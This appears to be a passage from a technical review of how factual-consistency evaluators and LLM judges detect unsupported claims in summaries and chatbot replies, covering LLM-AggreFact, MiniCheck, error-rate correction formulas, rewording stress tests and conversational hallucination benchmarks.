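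Some existing test sets are close to the separating set that the definition calls for, and results on them depend on the model. According to *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), classifiers trained on SNLI were right on fewer than 10 percent of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, a set designed to exploit a bias towards word overlap. But the 11-billion-parameter classifier in *TRUE* had a ROC AUC of 86.4 percent on PAWS, where token F1 was at chance, so it does not meet the first condition on those pairs.

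Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, took inconsistent summaries that people had minimally corrected and measured how much each correction raised a metric's score. They then measured the effect of leaving the error in place and appending a random sentence from the source. For four of the six metrics, including SummaC and two other trained classifiers, the extra sentence often raised the score at least as much as the correction did. The exceptions were QuestEval, which hardly responded to either change, and a judge based on GPT-4o mini.

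Cues other than copying can also inflate a score. Appending the meaningless fragment "the document discusses", which does not come from the source, raised the same four metrics' scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction.

The appended source sentence is also supported, so a metric that averages over sentences should rise a little even if it ignores copying. Ramprasad and Wallace could have isolated copying by separately appending a paraphrase of the same sentence. If both versions raised the score equally, averaging would explain the rise, but any extra rise from the verbatim sentence would measure the metric's preference for copied wording. The same comparison would work on chatbot replies, with a second sentence from the source either quoted or reworded.

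## Large-model evaluators on LLM-AggreFact and under rewording

The judge based on GPT-4o mini did well in Ramprasad and Wallace's test, so larger models, and small models trained on data that larger ones wrote, may depend less on copied wording than earlier classifiers do. Two recent studies provide evidence on this, one by comparing evaluators with human labels and the other by rewording summaries and measuring how much the scores change.

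### The benchmark

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark built from ten existing datasets. Each example pairs a claim, usually one sentence, with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it. Partial support counts as unsupported.

| Claims | Datasets | Mean document length (words) | Unsupported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 2 | 370 and 563 | 49 and 10 |
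| Summaries of interviews and council meetings | 2 | 922 and 915 | 24 and 19 |
| Long answers to questions | 2 | 380 and 506 | 41 and 20 |
| Answers from AI search engines | 1 | 1,841 | 27 |
| Reasoning steps and single facts from models' answers | 2 | 103 and 100 | 77 and 76 |
| Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite | 1 | 1,683 | 69 |

Tang and colleagues left out collections such as HaluEval because they wanted errors that models make without being told to. They later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, which contains summaries, answers based on retrieved passages, and business descriptions written from Yelp data.

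### MiniCheck and its training data

Checking claims with a large model is expensive. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls to the model. Tang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to write training data for small classifiers called MiniCheck.

The first method starts from a claim and produces documents for it. One claim, from Wikipedia, is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000.

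1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts, such as the number of people and the stadium's capacity.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and the other that renovations doubled this.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that conveys all these sentences in its own words. The passage supports the claim, although the number 3,000 does not occur in it.
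4. GPT-4 writes more passages, leaving out one sentence each time. Without the renovation, the passage no longer supports the stated capacity. A check by GPT-4 removed 53 percent of these passages because they still supported the claim.
5. A program pairs the passages with the full claim and with shorter claims made from some of its facts. The passage without the renovation still supports the shorter claim about the caravan.

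The same claim thus appears with both supporting and non-supporting passages, which differ by about one sentence, so word overlap should predict the label poorly.

The second method starts from real news articles. A program cuts an article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The program then deletes one sentence at a time from a part, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text supports. GPT-4 also checks each summary against the other two parts of the article.

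Each method supplied about 7,000 examples. For two of the three models, Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing NLI dataset. In a check of 80 synthetic examples, about one in five labels was wrong.

The synthetic examples were still very useful. Without them, the average balanced accuracy of MiniCheck-FT5, the best of these models, dropped from 74.7 to 59.9 percent on the ten original datasets. GPT-4 scored 75.3 percent, the simpler version of SummaC 67.9, and an 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier from the *TRUE* team 61.0. MiniCheck-FT5 has 770 million parameters, and running it on the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

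LLM-AggreFact's undated *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B first. Bespoke Labs trained this 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 and reports its average as 77.4 percent in *Bespoke MiniCheck*. The leaderboard's other models include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others from 2024, so first place does not mean that it beats current models. Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank*, a listing of other researchers' results, gives GPT-5 a macro-F1 of 87.6 on council-meeting summaries in January 2026, compared with 77.8 for a MiniCheck model.

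### Long documents and the maximum score

MiniCheck-FT5 processes about 500 words at a time. For a longer document, a program cuts the text at sentence boundaries into chunks d₁, …, d_K, scores the claim c against each chunk, and keeps the highest score:

score = maxₖ M(dₖ, c)

The claim passes if its highest chunk score is above 0.5. Suppose three chunks score 0.08, 0.91 and 0.15. The maximum is 0.91, so the claim passes, as it should if the second chunk contains the evidence. The mean is 0.38, which would fail the claim only because the other two chunks are about other things.

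Taking the maximum score across chunks fails when a claim needs evidence from two of them. If the stadium's old capacity is in the first chunk and the renovation is in the third, neither chunk alone supports a capacity of 3,000. SummaC has the same weakness when the evidence is split between sentences.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured the effect of chunking with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can process a long document whole. They ran it on both full documents and 500-word chunks. On the Wikipedia claims with documents longer than 500 words, chunking lowered the share of supported claims the model accepted from 84.4 to 63.3 percent and raised the share of unsupported claims it caught from 86.5 to 90.6 percent.

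Using several chunks can also give an unsupported claim several chances to be accepted by mistake. But the loss of evidence mattered more, and chunking lowered the share of accepted claims on every dataset with long documents. Most of the other losses were smaller than the one on Wikipedia claims. Claims were most likely to change from supported to unsupported when no single chunk contained all the word pairs the claim shared with the document.

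### Similar accuracy, different errors

Godbole and Jia compared five evaluators on LLM-AggreFact's validation data: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bespoke-7B and two smaller MiniCheck models. They treated the four parts of RAGTruth separately, which made 14 datasets. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B had almost the same average balanced accuracy, 76.9 and 76.7 percent.

However, the two evaluators often flagged different claims as unsupported. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims both evaluators flagged by the number at least one flagged. The overlap was below 50 percent on five of the 14 datasets and below 65 percent on nine. This measure is strict. If each evaluator flags 100 claims and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43 percent. A developer who studies the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions with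 each evaluator.

Balanced accuracy also does not show which kind of error an evaluator makes. On expert-written questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68 percent of supported claims and caught 53 percent of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B accepted 53 percent and caught 67 percent. Both have a balanced accuracy of about 60 percent, but GPT-4 Turbo would accept more unsupported claims and Bespoke-7B would reject more supported ones.

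Evaluators with similar balanced accuracy can produce very different estimates of how often a system makes unsupported claims. For the six systems that summarised interviews, GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had balanced accuracies of 68.5 and 68.8 percent on this dataset. According to the human labels, between 18.6 and 20.4 percent of each system's sentences were unsupported. The range was 6.3 to 12.7 percent with GPT-4 Turbo and 29.7 to 35.6 percent with MiniCheck-RoBERTa. The gap is wider for whole summaries, because one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary count as unsupported. For one system, the share of unsupported summaries was 49.0 percent according to the human labels, 19.2 percent with GPT-4 Turbo and 78.8 percent with MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

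### How errors distort a measured rate

A short formula accounts for these distortions. Let p be the true share of unsupported replies, t the share of unsupported replies that the evaluator catches, and f the share of supported replies that it flags by mistake. The share it reports, r, is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

r = p × t + (1 − p) × f

If an evaluator with t = 0.60 and f = 0.10 checks 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unsupported, it catches 60 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 supported replies. It therefore flags 150 replies as unsupported, or 15 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

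The same evaluator can also report too low a rate. If 40 percent of replies were unsupported, it would report 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 30 percent. Its two kinds of error cancel only when the true rate is 20 percent. An evaluator with fixed error rates will thus overstate the rate of unsupported replies for good chatbots and understate it for bad ones.

False alarms also help explain why evaluators flag different claims. In the example where 10 percent of replies are unsupported, 90 of the 150 flags are false alarms. If two evaluators with these rates made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 45 of the 255 replies that at least one of them flagged, an overlap of 18 percent. Godbole and Jia did find lower overlap on datasets where unsupported claims were rare.

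If two systems have the same t and f, the measured difference between their rates is (t − f) times the true difference. In the example, the measured difference is half the true one, which makes real differences harder to tell from chance.

Godbole and Jia tested how often this affects comparisons, using eight datasets with output from six systems each. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the rates of unsupported claims differed significantly according to the human labels and according to the evaluator. On average, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the labels on 26 percent of pairs and Bespoke-7B on 20 percent. Neither evaluator ever reversed a significant difference; they either missed a difference or found one that the labels did not show.

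On summaries of council meetings, five of 15 pairs differed significantly according to the labels, and Bespoke-7B detected none of these differences. It caught 64 percent of unsupported claims in these summaries and wrongly flagged 9 percent of supported ones, so it would shrink a typical difference to about 54 percent of its true size.

Shrinkage cannot create a difference between systems whose true rates are equal. A difference can appear only if t or f varies between systems, or by chance. On the interview summaries, the labels showed no significant differences between systems, but GPT-4 Turbo's judgments showed five. All five probably involve one system, whose rate under GPT-4 Turbo was 6.3 percent, compared with 11.2 to 12.7 percent for the others.

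### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (r − f) / (t − f)

In the example, this is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 10 percent, which is the true rate. Finding t and f requires human-labeled replies.

Godbole and Jia tried the correction on Bespoke-7B's output for RAGTruth. They estimated t and f from the labelled claims of one system, corrected the reported rates of the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn. They also tried moving the evaluator's cut-off until it flagged the same share of the labelled system's claims as people had labelled unsupported. The table gives the average error in the estimated rates, in percentage points.

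| RAGTruth subset | No correction | Formula | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers from retrieved passages | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula is exact, but wrong values of t and f made the estimates worse on three of the four subsets. One cause is having too few unsupported examples to estimate t. If the labelled set in the example above contains only ten, an evaluator that catches 60 percent in the long run could easily catch four or eight of them, and the corrected rate would then be 16.7 or 7.1 percent instead of 10. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, only 0.8 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims were unsupported, and estimating t and f from that system raised the average error from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Estimating them from Llama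 2 13B, which had 9.6 percent unsupported claims, lowered the error from 3.5 to 1.8 points.

Godbole and Jia therefore advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors. But on the summaries of recent news, the formula did worse than no correction even when its estimates came from the system with the most errors.

The correction also fails if t and f differ between the labelled system and the one under test. On the answers from retrieved passages, Bespoke-7B flagged 26.2 percent of Llama 2 70B's claims, although only 3.6 percent were unsupported. Even if it flagged every unsupported claim, it must also have flagged at least 23 percent of the supported ones. On the same questions, it flagged 4.3 percent of GPT-4's claims, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about 4 percent, and no single value of f could correct the results for both systems.

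Finally, the formula is unreliable when t is close to f, because the division then magnifies small errors, and it gives a negative rate when r is below f. Godbole and Jia set negative results to zero, which can make a failed correction look successful. This probably happened to every estimate for the answers from retrieved passages when the correction was calibrated on GPT-4. The average error fell from 16.5 to 5.6 points, but 5.6 percent is also the average true rate of the other five systems, and the largest error equals the largest true rate.

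Adjusting the cut-off was more reliable, but it requires an evaluator that returns a score rather than a plain yes or no. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy, however, increased the average error on all four subsets. Balanced accuracy gives the few unsupported claims as much weight as the many supported ones, so the cut-off that maximizes it can produce many false alarms.

### Copied errors and reworded facts

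To find out which claims the evaluators got wrong, Godbole and Jia used ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the document. The French cuisine sentence with "not" inserted has 11 two-word sequences, nine of which occur in the document, so it scores 0.82. The paraphrase about what the French ate scores 0.

They grouped the datasets into five types of task, divided the claims of each type into five bands by ROUGE-2 precision, and measured the evaluators' accuracy in each band. In the bands with the most copying, the evaluators missed many unsupported claims, including about half of those in summaries and long answers. In the bands with the least copying, all five evaluators rejected more of the supported claims. Older metrics showed the same pattern on BEGIN.

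Godbole and Jia measured accuracy separately for supported and unsupported claims, which avoids the problem with the F1 scores of the BEGIN classifiers.

They conclude that the evaluators rely heavily on surface matches, but the claims in different bands differ in more than wording. An unsupported claim that copies most of its wording from the source often has only one wrong detail, which is easy to miss. A supported claim with few matching words may require an inference, and people may disagree about whether the source supports it. Both kinds of claim could be harder even for an evaluator that ignored word overlap. Separating the effect of wording from that of difficulty requires comparing claims that have the same content but different wording.

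### Rewording the same summary

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used GPT-4o to rewrite human-written summaries of science-fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers. The source documents average about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. Seven kinds of rewrite were meant to leave the summaries factually consistent:

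- paraphrasing
- simplifying complex sentences
- replacing words with synonyms
- using a less varied vocabulary
- condensing the summary
- adding logically equivalent negations
- inserting an unrelated sentence from the source

They scored the original and rewritten summaries with six metrics: BARTScore, two versions of SummaC, Bespoke-7B (which they call MiniCheck), AlignScore and UniEval. AlignScore is a classifier trained on several tasks, including NLI and question answering, and UniEval rates several qualities of a text, including consistency. A good metric should give both versions about the same score. The table shows the average scores for the legal summaries, where paraphrasing had the largest effect.

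| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SummaC (simpler version) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SummaC (trained version) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Paraphrasing changed MiniCheck's average by no more than 0.01 on any of the three datasets. Simplifying, substituting synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary and condensing changed it by at most 0.03. UniEval was nearly as stable, while AlignScore, BARTScore and the trained version of SummaC dropped sharply on the legal summaries.

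The other two datasets are less informative about these weaker metrics. BARTScore's average for the original story summaries was 0.03, which left almost no room for it to fall. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Across all seven rewrites combined, MiniCheck was among the three metrics whose scores for individual story summaries changed most.

MiniCheck also had the advantage of receiving the whole document. For the other metrics, a program picked the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, added their neighbours, and kept the highest score. A paraphrase can change which sentences the program picks, so part of the drop in the other scores may come from the change in evidence. When MiniCheck received only short extracts from the legal judgments, its average score for the original summaries fell from 0.84 to between 0.47 and 0.60. Without human labels, it is unclear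 which score is most accurate, but 0.84 is more plausible because people wrote these summaries from the full documents.

Inserting an unrelated source sentence raised the trained SummaC's average score on the legal summaries from 0.33 to 0.42. Averaging could explain the rise, as in Ramprasad and Wallace's test. The summaries have about four sentences each, and one extra sentence with a perfect score would raise the average to about 0.46.

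### The disputed negations

The negated summaries produced the largest drops. MiniCheck's average fell from 0.84 to 0.40 on the legal summaries, from 0.56 to 0.30 on the stories and from 0.32 to 0.19 on the computer science papers. UniEval's average fell by more than half on all three. Mujahid and colleagues interpret these drops as a failure to recognise equivalent statements.

However, many of the negated statements were not equivalent to the originals. In one example, the original summary says that data-driven neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics, usually from large datasets. The rewrite says that they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics, usually from small datasets". A metric should give the rewrite a lower score.

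The researchers checked all the rewrites with an NLI model. It flagged 54 to 68 percent of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the original, and no more than 5.2 percent in any other type of rewrite. The researchers argue that a summary can keep its meaning even when a sentence in it looks contradictory on its own, and that people would have to check each statement against the source to settle the question. That argument is hard to apply to the example about neural solvers.

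MiniCheck and UniEval may therefore have given low scores because they detected real errors. On the stories, AlignScore rose slightly after negation, from 0.18 to 0.20. If most of those negations changed the meaning, AlignScore failed to detect the errors they introduced.

### Weighing the two studies

Both studies tested Bespoke-7B. Godbole and Jia found that it rejected supported claims more often when they shared few word pairs with the source, while Mujahid and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely changed its average score. These results seem to conflict, but both can be true. The human-written summaries probably already reworded their sources heavily, so another paraphrase would not have reduced the overlap much. The supported claims with low overlap in the first study may also have been difficult for reasons other than their wording.

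The rewording study makes it less likely that Bespoke-7B simply counts shared words, but it did not include summaries known to be wrong, so it can't show whether the evaluator catches errors in heavily copied text. The best evidence on that is Godbole and Jia's comparison with human labels, in which the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copying in summaries and long answers. Even if they miss these errors because the errors are small, a developer who uses one of these evaluators as a filter will let many of them through.

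### What applies to dialogue

None of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact consists of chat replies. The interviews and council meetings are conversations, but they are the source documents, and the claims are summaries of them.

The formula for measured rates applies to any evaluator that gives yes-or-no answers, including one that checks chat replies. The benchmark's values of t and f do not transfer to chat replies, since they varied widely even among its own datasets. Chunking matters less for the three dialogue corpora, because most sources in BEGIN would fit in a single chunk. It would matter for a chatbot that answers from long documents, or for a test that uses whole CMU-DoG documents.

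Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims to make sense on their own, which changed 11 to 57 percent of the claims, depending on the dataset. Average accuracy did not improve for GPT-4 or for any MiniCheck model. Tang and colleagues suggest that models can often guess the missing context, particularly when the document concerns the same subject, but they still expect this rewriting to be necessary in general. Pronouns might be a greater problem in chat, because a reply can depend on something that only the user has mentioned, and the source would not help an evaluator guess what it was.

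Small talk is largely untested. The search-engine dataset and one other include only statements that annotators considered worth checking, so they would exclude a greeting or a remark about a favourite song. If an evaluator flags such remarks, its false-alarm rate will depend on how chatty the chatbot is. Suppose two chatbots each make unsupported factual claims in 10 percent of replies, and the evaluator catches 60 percent of these. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the terse chatbot's good replies and 20 percent of the chatty one's, it will flag 10.5 percent of the terse chatbot's replies overall and 24 percent of the chatty one's. False-alarm rates can differ this much between systems, as shown by RAGTruth's answers from retrieved passages, its task most like source-based chat. To compare two chatbots fairly, a developer would need labelled replies from both.

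## Language models as judges, compared with ROUGE and with human labels

An entailment classifier learns from its training labels whether a friendly remark counts as unsupported, so a developer who wants a different rule has to relabel the data and retrain the classifier. With a judge model, the developer can change the rule by rewriting a sentence in the prompt.

### What the prompt contains

A prompt for judging a chatbot's reply normally contains:

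- the source text
- the conversation so far, or at least the user's last message
- the reply
- a criterion that defines what counts as unsupported
- the form of the verdict, such as yes or no, a probability, or a quotation of the unsupported words

The judging criterion settles most disputed cases. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) told their judges to flag a response if at least one substantive factual claim contradicts the supplied context or cannot reasonably be inferred from it, even if the claim might be true. The judges had to accept responses that leave out details, decline to answer, paraphrase, or contain "harmless introductory or meta wording".

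Under this criterion, the remark about Justin Timberlake fails and an admission of ignorance passes. "I love Pecan pie" is harder to classify because the criterion does not cover personal remarks. A developer of a chatbot for casual conversation would have to add a sentence about them to the criterion, choosing between BEGIN's strict rule and TRUE's lenient one.

A judge's verdict is easier to check when it quotes the unsupported words. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked the judge for a reason first, then for the shortest string of words in a summary that the article does not support, or "none". Their program counted any other answer as a flag. For the reversed reply about French cuisine, a good judge would quote the clause about who influenced whom, and a developer could compare it with the source in seconds.

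A developer can also have a model split the reply into single claims and judge each one, accepting the reply only if every claim passes. This catches more errors but also rejects more good replies, as does replacing SummaC's mean with its minimum. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent, of fully supported replies with four claims.

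### ROUGE and a judge as sources of labels

The most direct comparison between ROUGE and a language model judge comes from question answering, where researchers build detectors that try to spot wrong answers from signals such as perplexity, without looking anything up. To test a detector, they need each answer labeled right or wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L for this, counting an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3 against a reference answer.

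Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared these labels with labels from GPT-4o mini, which saw the question and the reference answer and judged each model answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. Three people then checked 200 answers by the language model Mistral 7B to questions from Google searches.

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
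|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The last column is consistent with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It cannot be the share of matching labels, because ROUGE's precision and recall imply a share larger than 0.142. All six figures in the table fit if people labeled 70 of the 200 answers wrong, the judge flagged 91 answers, and ROUGE flagged 167, with each flagging 67 of the 70. In that case, the judge's labels would match the human labels on 86.5 percent of the answers, and ROUGE's on 48.5 percent. The judge would have rejected 24 of the 130 good answers, and ROUGE 100.

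Janiak and colleagues give conflicting accounts of ROUGE's precision and recall. In the section on human evaluation, they write that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations, while their table and abstract report low precision and high recall. Their examples support the table. "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" is a correct answer, but the reference is "1813", so its ROUGE-L score is 2/13, or 0.15. With a one-word reference, any answer of more than five words scores below 0.3. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

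The 200 answers are not a typical sample either. Janiak and colleagues chose them around cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, to study how ROUGE fails, so 0.142 makes ROUGE look worse than it is on ordinary answers. But the disagreement is large on the full set too. When the prompt contained no example answers, ROUGE marked 7.8 percent of Mistral's answers to these questions as correct and the judge marked 39.0 percent, so they disagreed on at least 31 percent of the answers. Adding five short examples to the prompt, which encouraged brief answers, narrowed the gap to 20.9 percent versus 35.8 percent.

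Replacing ROUGE labels with the judge's labels changed the detectors' scores. On Mistral's answers to the same questions, the perplexity detector's ROC AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper's abstract gives this as a drop of "45.9 percent" because it divides the difference by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31 percent. Some detectors scored higher with the judge's labels. On trivia questions answered by Llama 3.1, for example, the perplexity detector's ROC AUC rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

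A detector that measures only an answer's length scored 0.934 on Mistral's answers with ROUGE labels, but 0.634 with the judge's labels. ROUGE had marked long answers as wrong, so any detector that responded to length appeared to find errors.

These results have limited bearing on chatbots for two reasons. First, much of ROUGE's poor performance comes from the fixed cut-off. Without one, ROUGE's scores separated the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected with an average ROC AUC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, better than BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC or UniEval. Second, both models answered from memory, and ROUGE compared their answers with a reference. The study is therefore further evidence against measuring overlap with a reference, but it did not test overlap between a reply and its source.

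### The same accuracy with opposite errors

Liu and colleagues used RAGTruth to test judges on checking responses against a source text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) lists the six models that generated RAGTruth's responses: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. The test used 2,675 responses, and human annotators had found unsupported content in 943 of them.

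One judge was gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The other five were decision models, which return only a label from a fixed list and a probability for each option. They included pplx from Perplexity, jev from TypeSafe AI, and gpt-6-luna from OpenAI.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy (%) | Inconsistent responses missed (%) | Consistent responses flagged (%) | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
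| gpt-6-sol | 82.65 | 5.9 | 28.8 | $10.97 |
| pplx | 82.66 | 31.5 | 3.2 | $0.09 |
| jev | 82.53 | 20.6 | 14.4 | $0.22 |
| gpt-6-luna | 64.04 | 2 | 70 | $0.44 |

The top three rows have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but the judges would give a developer very different estimates of how often a chatbot is inconsistent. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, 100 of them inconsistent. At the rates in the table, gpt-6-sol catches 94 of the 100 and wrongly flags 259 of the other 900, so it labels 35 percent of the replies inconsistent. pplx catches 68 or 69 and wrongly flags 29, so it labels just under 10 percent inconsistent.

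pplx's figure is almost exactly right, but only because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel when about 9 percent of replies are inconsistent. Real chatbots vary far more than that. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), annotators found unsupported content in 4.4 percent of GPT-4's answers to RAGTruth's questions and 51.2 percent of those from the smallest Llama 2. The formula that links error rates to measured rates gives the following results, assuming that the judges' error rates stay the same for every chatbot.

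| True share of inconsistent replies (%) | Reported by gpt-6-sol (%) | Reported by pplx (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 31.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 35.3 | 9.7 |
| 51.2 | 62.2 | 36.6 |

Neither judge gives a usable estimate across the whole range. Both put the gap between the best and the worst chatbot at 30.6 points, when the true gap is 46.8. Judges with equal balanced accuracy shrink differences by the same factor, because that factor, t − f in the earlier formula, equals 2B − 1, where B is the balanced accuracy as a fraction. Here it is about 0.65, so the two judges are about equally useful for ranking chatbots. As a filter, gpt-6-sol lets few errors through but blocks more than a quarter of the good replies, while pplx blocks few good replies but lets many more errors through.

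The errors that pplx misses are mostly small. It detected 96 percent of responses with three or more unsupported passages but only 57 percent of those with one, compared with 91 percent for gpt-6-sol on responses with one. When annotators had marked all of a response's unsupported passages as subtle, pplx detected 42 percent. A chat reply is a sentence or two long and seldom contains more than one error, so pplx would probably miss more than 31.5 percent of inconsistent chat replies.

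### Cost and confidence

At the prices Liu and colleagues recorded, checking a million responses of this length would cost about $4,100 with gpt-6-sol and $34 with pplx. gpt-6-sol took an average of 2 seconds per response and pplx took a third of a second. These differences matter to a developer who wants to check every reply before a user reads it, but hardly matter for measuring how often a chatbot goes wrong. A random sample of 1,000 replies is enough to estimate the flagged share to within about 3 percentage points, and gpt-6-sol can judge that sample for about $4.

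A judge that returns a probability could also show which of its verdicts need checking. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the verdicts given with 90 percent confidence are correct. Liu and colleagues measured calibration on RAGTruth and on four other kinds of error, such as broken instructions and self-contradiction. Averaged over all five, gpt-6-sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points. It gave 88 percent of its verdicts at least 90 percent confidence, and those verdicts included 69 percent of its mistakes. A person who checked only the verdicts below 90 percent confidence would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

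Four of the five decision models were overconfident by only 4 to 12 points. The comparison with gpt-6-sol is not quite even, because gpt-6-sol had to estimate its own confidence, while the decision models return probabilities directly. The decision models' confidence was informative enough to determine which cases to pass to a second model. On RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues used pplx for the cases where its confidence was high and passed the rest to jev. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.6 percent, about 2 points above gpt-6-sol, at little more than 1 percent of gpt-6-sol's cost. They chose the share of cases to pass on using the same responses they tested on, but choosing it on separate responses lowered the results by no more than about half a point.

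*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for general judging tasks, in which a stronger generative model gives a second opinion. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, jev's judgment would be final for 3,744 of 4,850 items, and the other 1,106 would go to the stronger model. Jev got 96 items wrong when its confidence was below 0.6, and GPT-6 got 63 of those right.

### Judging a reply within its conversation

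Each response in RAGTruth answers a single request. In a conversation, the judge also has to check a reply against earlier turns, which can contain facts that the reply relies on or contradicts.

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on conversations based on Korean financial documents. The judge receives the earlier questions and answers, the current question, ten retrieved passages and the reply, and must decide whether the reply is grounded in the passages and the history together. GPT-4o wrote conversations that were faithful to the documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then inserted errors by changing a few words, such as a number, a financial term or a statement that had to match an earlier turn. People reviewed and corrected the results. The test set has 404 faithful and 404 faulty examples, so random guessing would be right half the time.

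Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 86.4 percent of the examples correctly, GPT-5 83.3 percent and GPT-4o 71.5 percent. The judges did worst on refusals. A reply such as "the documents do not cover this" is correct only if the answer is missing from the passages. When the judges had to sort replies into faithful answers, hallucinations, and justified or unjustified refusals, GPT-5 classified 81.0 percent of the hallucinations correctly but only 62.5 percent of the refusals. Commercial models recognised unjustified refusals well but tended to treat justified ones as faults too. The dispute over generic replies in BEGIN and TRUE is similar but less fine-grained, because neither scheme records whether the source contained an answer that the chatbot should have given.

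Training helped, as it had for older classifiers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on similar examples, with a short rationale for each label, classified 75 percent of the refusals correctly. Overall, it classified 89.6 percent of the examples correctly, compared with 85.5 percent for GPT-5. The same procedure produced its training examples and the test examples, so its lead may be smaller on a real chatbot's errors.

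In a field test of a Korean financial chatbot, experts confirmed 224 hallucinations. The largest group was 82 unsupported additions, and in another 65 cases, the chatbot answered a question that its source passages could not answer. Only 11 hallucinations were inconsistencies with an earlier turn.

*K-FinHallu* reports agreement for the quality checks during construction, not for the final labels. When rating whether an inserted error was of the intended kind, people agreed with each other 85 percent of the time, and a judge model agreed with them 77 percent of the time.

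Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, judged whole conversations instead. They tested voice agents that handle calls about flights, staff benefits and IT support. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, received the transcript, the agent's instructions and the results of every database query the agent had made. It rated five kinds of failure from 1 (serious) to 3 (none):

- using a value in a query that nobody had supplied
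- misreporting what a query returned
- breaking a policy
- acting on an ambiguous request without asking
- stating anything else that had no source

Each conversation's score was the lowest of its five ratings, so one serious fault fails the whole conversation. This standard is much stricter than scoring each reply separately. If each reply in an eight-reply conversation has an independent 5 percent chance of a fault, only about 66 percent of conversations have no faults. The standard is also broader than factual consistency, since an agent can break a policy without misstating anything.

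Two linguists rated 63 conversations. Agreement, measured by a kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.836 between the judge and the linguists and 0.740 between the two linguists. This does not show that the judge was better than a person, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the linguists had read the verdicts of three candidate judges, including Claude's, before giving their own ratings. Bogavelli and colleagues showed them the verdicts because people found it hard to spot subtle failures in long transcripts unaided. Both linguists may have followed the same suggestions, which would raise their agreement with the judge.

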